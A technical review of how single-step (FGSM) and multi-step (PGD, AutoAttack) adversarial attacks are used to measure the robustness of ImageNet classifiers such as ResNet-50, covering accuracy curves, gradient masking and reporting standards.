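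The result has problems beyond the sample. If none of the eight correctly classified pictures changed category, the attack's true success rate is unlikely to be above about 31%, yet attacks of a single level usually fool ordinary networks far more often than that. The network also became more confident in its prediction on all 15 pictures. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to FGSM being targeted, but the standard attack has no target. It raises the loss for the correct label, which should make the network less confident on pictures it still gets right. A reversed sign in the code would produce this pattern, as would an attack that steps towards the predicted category. The result is therefore weak evidence even about these 15 pictures.

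### Two kinds of accuracy curve

A program can build an accuracy curve in two ways. For a fixed-size curve, it attacks every picture at each ε in the grid and counts the correct answers. For a smallest-change curve, it finds each picture's threshold, which is the smallest ε at which the network misclassifies it, then plots the share of pictures whose threshold is greater than each ε on the axis. Pictures that the network misclassifies without an attack have a threshold of zero.

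The fixed-size curve can rise as ε grows, but the smallest-change curve cannot, because a picture broken by a change of two levels counts as broken at every larger ε. Sarkar and colleagues' ResNeXt-50 had its highest error, 91.80%, at 5% on their scale, and the error fell to 90.74% at 10%. If they tested 5,000 pictures, at least 53 that failed at the smaller size were correct again at the larger one. Their other two networks, DenseNet-201 and VGG-19, show the same reversal. The smallest-change curve counts all of these pictures as broken, so it gives the tighter upper bound on true robust accuracy.

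*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* mentions the median smallest change as a common measure of robustness. The median is the ε at which the smallest-change curve crosses 50%.

Liu and colleagues use binary search to find the smallest ε at which the network misclassifies a picture. The program tests the middle of a range, keeps the lower half if the network is wrong and the upper half if it is right, and repeats. This works only if a picture misclassified at one size is also misclassified at every larger size, which FGSM does not guarantee, since a larger step can overshoot. For example, a network might misclassify a picture between 1 and 3 levels, classify it correctly from 3 to 10, and misclassify it again above 10. A search from 0 to 16 levels starts at 8, where the network is right, so it discards everything below 8. It ends near 10 instead of 1, which overstates the network's robustness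 on that picture by a factor of ten.

The appendix by Dong and colleagues describes a remedy, a line search followed by a binary search. The program tries increasing attack sizes until the model first misclassifies the picture, then searches only between that size and the previous one. It can still miss a range of sizes that cause misclassification if that range is narrower than the gap between two tested sizes, but small gaps are practical because FGSM can reuse the same gradient for every size.

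Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against attack strength, meaning the number of steps or queries at a fixed ε. For ImageNet, they fix ε at 16/255 under the ℓ∞ limit. FGSM takes only one step, so it contributes a single point to that graph.

### Why one value of ε is not enough

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting the whole curve so that a comparison would not depend on one chosen threshold. Most researchers did not do this at the time. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert examined 22 papers from three major machine-learning conferences and found that 12 reported results at only one perturbation size.

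They also showed how much the choice of attack size can matter. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each trained with a different defence. Robust loss trains a network using a mathematical bound on the damage an attack could do, and the universal margin method pushes category boundaries away from the training pictures.

| ε | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Universal margin method |
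|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. Its one-point gap to the universal margin method at 8/255 is too small to matter much, but the reversal against robust loss is clear. A researcher who preferred either adversarial training or robust loss could get the desired ranking by picking an ordinary-looking ε. Dong and colleagues found a similar reversal between two forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but at attack sizes of about 13 and 38 levels, well beyond those most researchers use.

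The same mechanism can explain the conflicting reports about Transformers and convolutional networks, which Liu and colleagues trace to different perturbation sizes. Suppose that a Transformer keeps 40% accuracy at one level and a convolutional network keeps 20%, while both are near zero at eight levels. Researchers testing at one level would find a large advantage for the Transformer, and those testing at eight would find almost none, without either group making a mistake. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues built ARES-Bench, which plots accuracy against perturbation size for 55 ImageNet models, including ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. It tests them with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, and with five other methods for transfer attacks.

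For FGSM, reporting the full curve of accuracy against the size of the change is safer than summarizing it. Maho and colleagues reduce the curve to two numbers, the clean accuracy and the size of change that halves that accuracy. These are enough to redraw the curve if accuracy falls exponentially with the size of the change, which they found it usually does, with an average fit (R²) of 99%. But they measured an ℓ2 attack tuned separately for each picture, and a fixed-size FGSM curve that levels off or rises again is not exponential.

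### What a report must state

Someone else can repeat or check a single-step accuracy curve only if the report gives:

- the architecture and the exact name of the weights, not "ResNet-50" or "default", with the software version
- the resizing, the crop and the size of the network's input
- confirmation that the network was in evaluation mode
- the scale on which the program added ε, and the largest change it actually measured, in levels
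- whether the program clipped the pictures, and whether it rounded them to 8 bits
- every value of ε, including zero
- the attack variant: which label it used, whether it had a random start, and which network supplied the gradient
- how many pictures the test used, how the researchers chose them, and the margin of error
- whether the percentages refer to all pictures or only to those classified correctly before the attack
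- whether the curve shows accuracy at each fixed ε or the share of pictures whose smallest breaking ε is larger, and how the program searched for that smallest value

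## The curve of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50

In a network trained without adversarial pictures, most of the accuracy loss from the single-step attack occurs by the time each colour value has moved by one or two levels. Beyond that, the curve is nearly flat and sometimes rises. Tests from 2016, 2024 and 2025, each on a different network, fit this pattern, but accuracy levels off near 8% in one, near 38% in another and above 92% in the third. All three figures are well above random guessing.

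### Measured accuracies

Räber, Plesner and colleagues studied image compression as a defence in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025). For comparison, they also attacked PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50 without any defence, at six values of ε. Their test pictures came from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily classified categories. The table shows their results beside those of Sarkar and colleagues for ResNeXt-50. The attack sizes for ResNeXt-50 are approximate because they depend on the unit correction explained in the previous section.

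| ε, in levels of 1/255 | ResNet-50, PyTorch weights, 3,925 Imagenette pictures (2025) | ResNeXt-50, probably 5,000 ImageNet pictures (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 89.8% |
| about 0.6 | | 22.1% |
| about 1.1 | | 12.4% |
| 2 | 92.3% | |
| about 2.9 | | 8.2% |
| 4 | 92.2% | |
| about 5.8 | | 9.3% |
| 6 | 92.6% | |
| 8 | 92.9% | |
| 10 | 93.5% | |
| 12 | 93.7% | |

ResNeXt-50's accuracy falls by 68 percentage points over the first 0.6 levels of attack size, by about 10 over the next 0.6, and by only 4 over the following 1.7. It then rises by a point.

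The ResNet-50 figures start at an attack size of 2/255, by which point accuracy has already stopped falling. Accuracy then rises from 92.2% at 4/255 to 93.7% at 12/255. The difference is about 59 pictures, more than sampling error would explain, so tripling the size of the attack made it slightly less effective.

The 92% does not apply to the full ImageNet task. With ten categories instead of 1,000, the attack has no closely related category to push a picture into, and random guessing already scores 10%. The network had probably also been trained on most of the pictures. Ten categories have only 500 ImageNet validation pictures between them, so the other 3,425 must come from elsewhere in ImageNet, most likely the training set.

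Räber and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, where clean accuracy was about 80%. They published the results as a graph and described the trends as generally the same, but at lower accuracies. A clean accuracy of 80% fits PyTorch's newer weights better than the original ones, but a rounded figure from 1,000 pictures is too imprecise to show which weights they used.

In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) attacked 44 ImageNet architectures, including ResNet-50, with FGSM at 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255 and plotted the results. Their score counts only pictures the model classified correctly before the attack, so multiplying a plotted value by clean accuracy, 76.3% for their ResNet-50, gives the accuracy on all pictures. They describe FGSM as a step towards the least likely category, which differs from the standard attack and gives a different curve.

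The height of the plateau varies widely even among ResNet-50s. At 4/255, the ResNet-50 in the table kept 92.2% accuracy, while the one in the 2020 paper on batch normalisation kept about 38%. Both were tested on tasks easier than ImageNet. Such differences come partly from the pictures and partly from ordinary training choices such as label smoothing, which are discussed below.

### An older curve with the same shape

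The most complete published figures for the full ImageNet task come from 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a different architecture from ResNet-50. Inception v3 had a clean accuracy of 76.8% in the FGSM test.

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM with the true label | Accuracy under the least-likely-class version |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 40.7% | 30.8% |
| 4/255 | 39.0% | 27.2% |
| 8/255 | 37.9% | 27.2% |
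| 16/255 | 36.7% | 29.5% |

FGSM lowered accuracy by 36.1 points at 2/255 and by only another 4.0 points between 2/255 and 16/255. At 16/255, where a careful viewer can see the change, the network still classified almost half as many pictures correctly as it did without an attack.

The flat part of the curve looks like a gentle slope on a logarithmic ε axis, because each doubling of ε lowers accuracy by one to two percentage points, but it looks nearly level on a linear axis. When two published curves use different axes, one network may therefore appear to level off and the other not, even if their accuracies are similar.

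The least-likely-class version lowers accuracy more at every size, but accuracy under it starts to rise after 8/255. The level at which accuracy flattens out also differs between set-ups. The error rates given earlier for FGSM on the same architecture correspond to accuracies of 31% to 37%, several points below the figures in the table.

These numbers are a reasonable guide to the shape of a ResNet-50 curve, because both networks are convolutional and have similar clean accuracy. They don't reliably indicate its height, because ResNeXt-50, which is much closer to ResNet-50 in design, plateaued about 30 points lower.

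### Why the curve flattens

A picture's margin, m, is the network's score for the correct category minus its highest score for any other category. The network classifies the picture correctly when m is positive. If the linear approximation held exactly, m would fall in a straight line as ε grew, and a picture misclassified at an ε of 1 level would also be misclassified at 2, 8 and 16 levels. Accuracy would then keep falling until the network classified hardly any pictures correctly.

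One curved term is enough to change this. Suppose that the margin of a picture is

m(ε) = 1 − 1.5ε + 0.25ε²

with ε in levels. The coefficient −1.5 is the slope at the original picture, which is all that the gradient measures. The term 0.25ε² describes how the slope changes further out. Setting m to zero gives

ε = (1.5 ± √(1.5² − 4 × 0.25 × 1)) / (2 × 0.25)

which is 0.76 or 5.24. The network misclassifies the picture between those two sizes and classifies it correctly everywhere else. At 8 levels the margin is 1 − 12 + 16 = 5, five times what it was without an attack, whereas the straight line would have predicted −11.

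The curve for a whole test set combines the results for many such pictures. The next table uses three invented pictures. Picture A is the example above, picture B has margin 1 − 1.5ε + 0.6ε², and picture C has margin 3 − 1.5ε + 0.1ε².

| ε, in levels | Margin of A | Margin of B | Margin of C | Correct at this ε | Not yet broken at any tested ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
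| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 4.6 | −1.4 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 27.4 | −2.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Although picture B's margin has the same initial slope as A's, B never fails, because its margin turns upwards before reaching zero. A margin of the form a − bε + cε² becomes negative only if b² is greater than 4ac. Picture C starts with a larger margin and fails later, starting at about 2.4 levels and recovering at about 12.6. As ε grows, accuracy therefore falls when more pictures fail than recover, stays level when the two balance, and rises when more recover than fail.

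The last column gives a smallest-change curve, the kind that Liu and colleagues plot in ARES-Bench. Such a curve can level off because of pictures like B, but it cannot rise as the Inception v3 figures do.

The margin curve can be expected to bend upwards, because FGSM's signs are the best choice at the original picture, but some become wrong as the picture moves and the gradient changes. If all gradient entries are equally large and a share p of the signs still agree, the margin falls at 2p − 1 times the rate it would with perfect agreement. With 60% agreement, that is a fifth of the full rate. At 50%, the direction is no better than a random one, so the margin stays roughly where it is. Below 50%, a larger step increases the margin.

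The parabola is a simplification, but it explains how a larger step can do less harm than a smaller one. A real margin is made up of many short linear pieces, the strongest competing category can change as ε increases, and no margin keeps growing with the square of ε.

The ResNet-50 test offers direct evidence that the gradient computed at the original picture becomes less useful farther from that picture. Räber and colleagues also ran an iterative version of FGSM, with ten steps of ε/4 each. At ε = 8/255, its first step is 2/255, so it produces the same picture as FGSM at 2/255. The network classified 92.3% of those pictures correctly, but only 4.0% after nine more steps, each with a new gradient. Harmful changes of up to 8/255 therefore existed for nearly all the pictures, but they did not follow the signs of the original gradient.

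The same comparison rules out another explanation, that the computer had rounded the gradients to zero. A zero gradient would also have stopped the iterative attack at its first step. At 12/255, the model still classified only 2.4% of the pictures correctly under that attack, so zero gradients can account for at most 2.4 points of a plateau more than 90 points high.

Because the height of the plateau depends so much on curvature, using it to rank networks by robustness can give the wrong order. Tang and colleagues found Vision Transformers (ViTs) less robust than residual networks under FGSM but more robust under AutoAttack. The 2025 figures for Imagenette show a similar reversal at 2/255, where ResNet-50 is more accurate than a ViT under FGSM (92.3% versus 91.1%) but less accurate under the iterative attack (11.1% versus 15.8%). At larger attack sizes, ResNet-50 is more accurate under both.

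### Steps towards a chosen category

A single gradient step rarely produces the particular wrong answer an attacker wants. Su and colleagues tested this in 2018 on 18 ImageNet networks, including ResNet-v2-50, ResNet-v2-101 and ResNet-v2-152. They drew 1,000 validation pictures at random and left out those that a network already misclassified. For each remaining picture, they chose a target category at random and took one step to lower the loss for that category, as the least-likely-class version does for the category the network rates least likely.

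The attack counted as successful only if the network chose the target category. Its success rate was below 3% for every network and every ε, and fell as ε grew. In the same experiments, the success rate of the untargeted attack rose with ε.

Curvature explains both results fairly well. An untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 999 wrong categories overtakes the correct one, while a targeted attack succeeds only if one chosen category overtakes all the others, which usually takes a much larger shift in the scores. The gradient at the original picture would have to stay accurate throughout that shift. A larger ε moves the picture further from the point where the gradient was accurate, so the network is more likely to put it in some third category.

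This also helps to explain the least-likely-class figures for Inception v3, where the attack left accuracy at only about 27% to 31%. Su and colleagues also tried the least likely category as the target and drew much the same conclusions as for random targets. A single step towards a remote category evidently pushes many pictures out of the right category without moving them into the intended one.

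The low targeted success rate is not evidence of robustness, because the iterative attack reached the chosen category very often on all 18 networks with only ten gradient steps.

### The effect of depth

Deeper residual networks resist the attack slightly better. In the best controlled comparison, Tang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 for 100 passes each through the training pictures, with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, augmentation and label smoothing. The larger ResNets were both more accurate and more robust across their adversarial tests, which included FGSM. The robustness score leaves out pictures that the network misclassified before the attack, so higher clean accuracy alone does not explain the gain.

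Su and colleagues reached the same conclusion using an iterative attack with a random target, searching for the smallest ε at which it succeeded. This ε increased slightly with depth among the ResNets, and also among the Inception networks and the DenseNets. They used pretrained networks, so training could have differed between families, but the agreement with the 2021 results makes it unlikely that training alone produced the effect within the ResNets.

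Neither comparison puts a figure on the gain under FGSM. Liu and colleagues do give figures for networks with adversarial training, tested on 1,000 ImageNet pictures at 4/255:

| Network, with adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | FGSM accuracy as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 44.5% | 66% |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 51.3% | 72% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.4% | 54.6% | 75% |

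Here the deepest network leads the shallowest by about ten points, far more than sampling error would produce. The 3.3-point gap between ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 is less certain. These figures support the direction of the effect, but they are not a reliable estimate of the size of the gain in ordinarily trained networks. Adversarial training is harder than ordinary training, so a larger network may benefit more from its extra capacity there.

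It is not clear which of the additional layers help. Tang and colleagues also trained "supernets", large networks from which many smaller ones can be cut, and compared smaller networks that differed in a single feature. Making the last stage deeper improved robustness to adversarial attacks. They found no clear relationship between robustness and the depth of the other stages or of the whole network. But the last stage is equally deep in ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, so its depth cannot explain why ResNet-152 does better than ResNet-50. Total size is a more likely reason, since larger networks were also more robust within the two ResNet supernets.

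A ResNet's depth gives it little protection if the attacker has access to a shallower ResNet. Su and colleagues found that nearly 100% of pictures altered by an iterative attack transferred between ResNets of different depths. They used an ε of 0.3, about 77/255, a change anyone would notice, so the rate at 4/255 could be much lower. They also found that FGSM pictures transferred at least as well as those from the stronger attacks, and better as ε grew. A large single step can therefore be useful against other networks even if it works poorly on the one that supplied the gradient.

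### Whether accuracy costs robustness

Su and colleagues are best known for a less encouraging result, that more accurate networks tend to be easier to fool. They summarised it in a formula for the ℓ∞ size of the change that the iterative attack needs to reach a random target, on the 0-to-1 scale:

size = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

The formula gives about 9.6 levels for AlexNet (56.9% accuracy), 4.7 for ResNet-v2-152 (77.8%), and 2.8 for NASNet (82.7%), the most accurate of the 18 networks. Halving a network's error rate would reduce the required change by about five levels. The researchers saw similar trends with an ℓ2 attack, and when they used only the 327 pictures that all 18 networks classified correctly.

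The formula is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was fitted to six networks on the Pareto frontier, meaning networks that no other network in the test beat on both accuracy and robustness. Robustness must fall as accuracy rises along any such frontier, because if one network beat another on both measures, the other would not be on the frontier. The selection therefore guarantees that the line slopes downward, and the data can determine only how steep it is and whether a logarithm fits.

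Networks off the frontier fit the rule less well. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for phones, was only 59.1% accurate, yet it was one of the easiest to fool. The ResNets also go against the rule, since the deeper ones were more accurate and slightly more robust.

Later benchmarks give mixed support for the trade-off. In an expanded version of their study, Tang and colleagues found that larger EfficientNets, another family of convolutional networks, were less robust under the ℓ∞ limit. They suspect this is because the input size in that family grows with the network, which gives the attack more colour values to change. Liu and colleagues noticed that some of the more accurate ordinarily trained networks, such as the Transformer Swin-B, lost accuracy especially quickly under AutoAttack. The ViTs, which are less accurate with ordinary training, resisted large changes best.

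In other comparisons, clean accuracy alone predicts little about robustness. WRN-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, two convolutional networks in the expanded study, have almost the same clean accuracy and number of parameters. At the smallest attack sizes, WRN-101-2 still correctly classified 9.6% of its initially correct pictures under every attack in the set, compared with 4.1% for RepVGG-B3. But among the adversarially trained networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the most accurate, Swin-L, was also the most robust.

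The trade-off reported in 2018 therefore does not hold in general. Deeper ResNets, for example, are both more accurate and somewhat more robust than ResNet-50. The trade-off does appear in some comparisons between architectures, but differences in design, input size and training may explain much of it.

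## Checking the curve with stronger attacks

If the single-step curve levels off above zero, the network may be robust, or one step may be too weak to find the changes that would fool it. Researchers check which by running stronger attacks at the same ε, usually the multi-step attack (PGD) first and then AutoAttack.

### The multi-step attack

For a picture x with label y, a program that runs PGD carries out these steps:

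1. Start: add a random amount between −ε and +ε to each colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Step: move every colour value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Projection: return any value that is more than ε from the original to that limit, and clip values below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of steps.
6. Restart: begin again from a new random point, and count the picture as misclassified if any run succeeds.

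Steps 2 to 4 amount to

x_next = clip(x_now + α · sign(∇L(x_now, y)))

where "clip" stands for both limits in step 4. With a single step of size α = ε and no random start, this is FGSM.

The attack's steps must add up to at least 2ε, the width of the permitted range. Tang and colleagues used 20 steps of 3ε/40, which add up to only 1.5ε. If the random start is uniform, about a quarter of the colour values start too far from the opposite limit to reach it. Liu and colleagues used 100 steps of 1/255 at ε = 4/255, which is more than enough to cross the range of 8/255.

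The number of steps also matters on networks that resist attack fairly well. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 and measured 50.0% accuracy after seven steps but 45.8% after twenty. The usual check is to raise the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.

A second check uses the gradient g at the final picture, where δ is the total change so far:

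C = Σ (ε|gᵢ| − δᵢgᵢ)

A term is zero when its colour value is already at the limit the gradient points to, so C measures how much further the loss could rise if it were linear from the current image. A value near zero suggests that the attack has converged, but C is also zero when the gradient itself is zero, so it cannot detect an attack that never left its starting point. C is known as the first-order stationary condition, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes diagnostics based on it.

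### One step and many steps at the same ε

The ten-step attack by Räber and colleagues allows a direct comparison with FGSM on PyTorch's ordinarily trained ResNet-50, using pictures from Imagenette.

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.3% | 11.1% |
| 8/255 | 92.9% | 4.0% |
| 12/255 | 93.7% | 2.4% |

The gap is already 81 percentage points at 2/255, and it widens because the two curves move in opposite directions. Tang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues published their multi-step results for the ordinary ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet task as graphs. Tang and colleagues do give numbers for PGD attacks of only half a level on two other ordinarily trained convolutional networks. WRN-101-2 still correctly classified 36.6% of the pictures it had initially got right, and RepVGG-B3 23.7%.

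*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 with 80.1% clean accuracy kept 52.5% under FGSM, 9.7% under PGD and 3.8% under AutoAttack, but the attacks were not the same size. The paper gives each attack's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which converts to a typical pixel change of 255 × 10^(−PSNR/20) levels, or about 49 levels for FGSM and 3 for PGD. FGSM left about five times as many pictures correctly classified as PGD did, even though its change was about sixteen times larger. Because the sizes differ, these figures cannot go on one accuracy curve, and FGSM might have done more damage at 3 levels than at 49.

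In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues also ran iterative attacks on their ordinarily trained Inception v3, using all of ImageNet. The attacks moved each pixel value by one level per step, with five steps at 4/255 and twenty at 16/255.

| ε | One step towards the least likely category | Many steps towards the least likely category | Many steps away from the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 31.4% |
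| 4/255 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 28.1% |
| 8/255 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 26.4% |
| 16/255 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 25.9% |

Repeated steps towards the least likely category removed nearly all of the network's accuracy by 8/255, so the plateau near 27% under single-step attacks does not show that the network is robust. Extra steps are not always enough, though. In the last column, twenty steps at 16/255 with the true label in the loss lowered accuracy barely more than one step towards the least likely category.

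Under the true-label attack at 16/255, the network ranked the correct category first for 25.9% of pictures and in its top five for 28.8%. The attack therefore pushed the right answer out of the top five for most pictures but had hardly any effect on about a quarter of them, which may explain what went wrong.

### How gradients mislead an attack

Gradient masking can make a network look robust in several ways.

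FGSM can overstate a network's robustness when the loss saturates. Suppose a network gives the correct category a score of 10 and the next best a score of 6. The second category then gets roughly e^−4, or 2%, of the probability. Multiplying all the network's scores by 30 changes no predicted labels, so its true robust accuracy stays the same. But the second category's probability drops to about e^−120, or 10^−52, which the usual 32-bit number format rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes zero too, and FGSM returns the original picture. PGD would fail in the same way, because a small random start stays in the flat region.

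Saturation could explain why the true-label attack hardly affected a quarter of the pictures on Inception v3, since the loss for the least likely category still has a large gradient when the network is confident. But the cause is uncertain because Kurakin and colleagues normally trained that network with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence.

**Broken or random gradients.** Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They found that seven of nine recent defences relied on misleading gradients, then broke six of the seven completely and one partly. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) summarises the three types of gradient problem they identified and their three remedies:

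- A shattered gradient comes from an operation such as rounding, whose slope is zero or undefined almost everywhere. The attacker runs the real operation forwards but uses a smooth substitute in the backward pass.
- A stochastic gradient comes from a network that alters its input at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Gradients can vanish or explode when they pass through a very long chain of computations. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

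An ordinary ResNet-50 in evaluation mode is neither random nor full of rounding operations, so these problems usually arise only when a defence adds something to it. *Auto-ART* gives a recent example, a defence that uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification. Researchers who cleaned each picture only once, or computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly, overestimated the defence's robustness.

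When the loss curves sharply, a correct gradient may predict its changes only over a very short distance. This is why accuracy under FGSM levels off on an ordinary ResNet-50 as the attack size increases. An attack that takes many small steps can often still make the network misclassify the picture. Researchers usually reserve "gradient masking" for networks whose gradients also misdirect multi-step attacks, or whose training encouraged gradients that misdirect single-step attacks.

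### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack combines four attacks, each of which makes up for a weakness in the others. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks and uses AutoAttack to test image networks.

The first, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, sets its step size automatically. It begins with large steps, halves them when the loss stops rising, and resumes from the best picture it has found. This catches networks that looked robust only because PGD used a poor step size.

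The second is a targeted Auto-PGD, which tries several wrong categories in turn and uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its simpler untargeted form, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_1st − z_3rd)

where z_y is the score of the correct category, z_other the highest score of any other category, and z_1st and z_3rd the highest and third-highest scores overall. With scores of 10, 6 and 5, the DLR is −4/5 = −0.8. Multiplying all three by 30 gives −120/150, which is also −0.8, so the trick that defeated the cross-entropy loss has no effect.

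The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the nearest picture that the network labels differently, rather than the picture with the highest loss within ε. The two PGD versions follow the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so they can miss changes that FAB finds in other directions.

Square Attack, the last of the four, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the picture and keeps a change only if it brings the network closer to an error. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out that misleading gradients are therefore unlikely to inflate an AutoAttack result. But random search is inefficient with 150,528 colour values, so Square Attack may fail on a picture that is not robust.

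AutoAttack often finds many errors that plain PGD misses. *Auto-ART* reports that when Croce and Hein used it to retest more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower for all but one, often by more than ten points. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network attacked at 8/255 had an accuracy of 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Liu and colleagues kept 44.5% accuracy under FGSM at 4/255, 38.7% under PGD and 34.1% under AutoAttack.

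### Warning signs in a curve

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also described symptoms that suggest masked gradients. Several of them are normal in a single-step curve and are grounds for suspicion only when the attack takes many steps.

Under a single-step attack, accuracy rises with ε for both the ordinary ResNet-50 on Imagenette and the ordinary Inception v3, so a rise doesn't show that anything is wrong. A multi-step attack should do at least as well with a larger ε, because it can still use every change allowed at a smaller ε, so if accuracy rises under a multi-step attack, the attack is failing.

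**Accuracy never gets close to zero.** This is also common with single-step attacks. At ε = 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey. The network must give all these grey pictures the same label, which is right for only 50 of the 50,000 validation pictures, or 0.1%. Any higher accuracy at that size means that the attack missed changes that would have made the network misclassify more pictures.

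*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports about 80% accuracy under PGD for a network trained at ε = 0.5. By the same argument, this cannot be the true robust accuracy if colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, because an attacker can then make every picture the same grey. Yet the network had passed several standard checks. PGD was stronger than FGSM, accuracy fell steadily as ε grew, and neither ten random restarts nor 2,000 steps made much difference. Passing these checks is therefore weak evidence that an attack has found the worst changes.

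A white-box attack should do better than a transfer or gradient-free attack that uses similar effort, because the white-box attacker has more information. But a single step is very little effort, so a multi-step transfer attack or thousands of random trials may beat it even on an ordinary network. The comparison becomes informative when the white-box attack is a well-run PGD.

**The single-step attack lowers accuracy more than the multi-step attack.** This is the most useful sign for someone who already has a single-step curve, because multi-step attacks lower accuracy far more on ordinary networks. When it appears, either the network or the multi-step attack needs checking. Liu and colleagues report one such case at an attack size of 4/255. XCiT-L, an adversarially trained Transformer, had 55.7% accuracy under FGSM and 57.1% under 100-step PGD, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 49.6%.

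Masking could explain the XCiT-L result, but two smaller networks of the same family, from the same source, show the normal order. An error in the figures is at least as likely. The paper also reports what appears to be the same Swin-B network twice, with identical clean, PGD and AutoAttack accuracies but FGSM accuracies of 63.2% and 73.4%.

### The case of adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed a defence that seemed to solve a hard problem, robustness on ImageNet at ε = 16/255. It trains the network to give similar scores, or logits, to a picture and its attacked version, by minimising

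L(x, y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f gives the network's scores, D measures the distance between two sets of scores, and λ is the weight given to that distance. The reported accuracy under a targeted PGD attack was 27.9%, compared with 1.5% for the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested a residual network released by the defence's developers. They first raised the number of PGD steps in the developers' evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100, which alone reduced accuracy significantly. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

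| Measurement at 16/255 | Result |
|---|---|
| Originally reported accuracy, targeted attack | 27.9% |
| Accuracy in the new test, targeted attack | 0.6% |
| Pictures moved into the attacker's chosen category | 98.6% |
| Accuracy in the new test, untargeted attack | 0.1% |

The targeted attack chose each target category at random. The original evaluation had tested only targeted attacks, which Engstrom and colleagues point out are easier to resist than untargeted ones.

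They also plotted the loss around individual pictures, along the FGSM direction and a random one. For some pictures, the defence had lowered the loss near the original picture and made the loss surface bumpier. Gradient descent needed more steps to get through this region, but it still reached a misclassification. At 16/255, the defended network and an ordinarily trained one both had roughly 0% accuracy, so the defence had mostly just slowed the attack.

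Engstrom and colleagues suggest that two features of the training objective may have contributed. It includes the loss on unaltered pictures, whereas Mądry and colleagues train only on attacked ones. It also uses targeted attacks, which do not look for the change that raises the loss most.

The developers accepted the new result but said that their published figures came from different networks, which they had not released. The test therefore shows that the released network was not robust, but leaves open whether the 27.9% was correct for the unreleased ones. It also shows that 20 steps can be too few, and raising the number to 100 takes only five times the computation.

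### What evaluators recommend now

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* remains the standard checklist. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarises the checklist's main recommendations as using several kinds of attack, verifying that they have converged, and adapting them to the defence. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) calls testing defences with AutoAttack an unwritten rule. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still warns that results are particularly sensitive to how researchers configure and implement the attacks.

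*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses FGSM and PGD rather than AutoAttack for its main robustness measure. It mentions criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability matters for a system that screens its inputs, but not for measuring accuracy within a fixed ε. The paper also compared its own measure with AutoAttack. In two training set-ups, robustness improved only under the paper's measure, but the differences were not statistically significant.

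AutoAttack's fixed settings are a more serious limitation, because a defence can have a weakness that none of the four attacks exploits. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, lists a CIFAR-10 defence that combines a ResNet-152 with a larger network. Its accuracy is 70.08% under AutoAttack and 69.71% under an attack adapted to the defence. The difference is small, but finding that out required the adapted attack. AutoAttack is normally enough for a ResNet-50 with no added defence, because there is little for an attack to adapt to.

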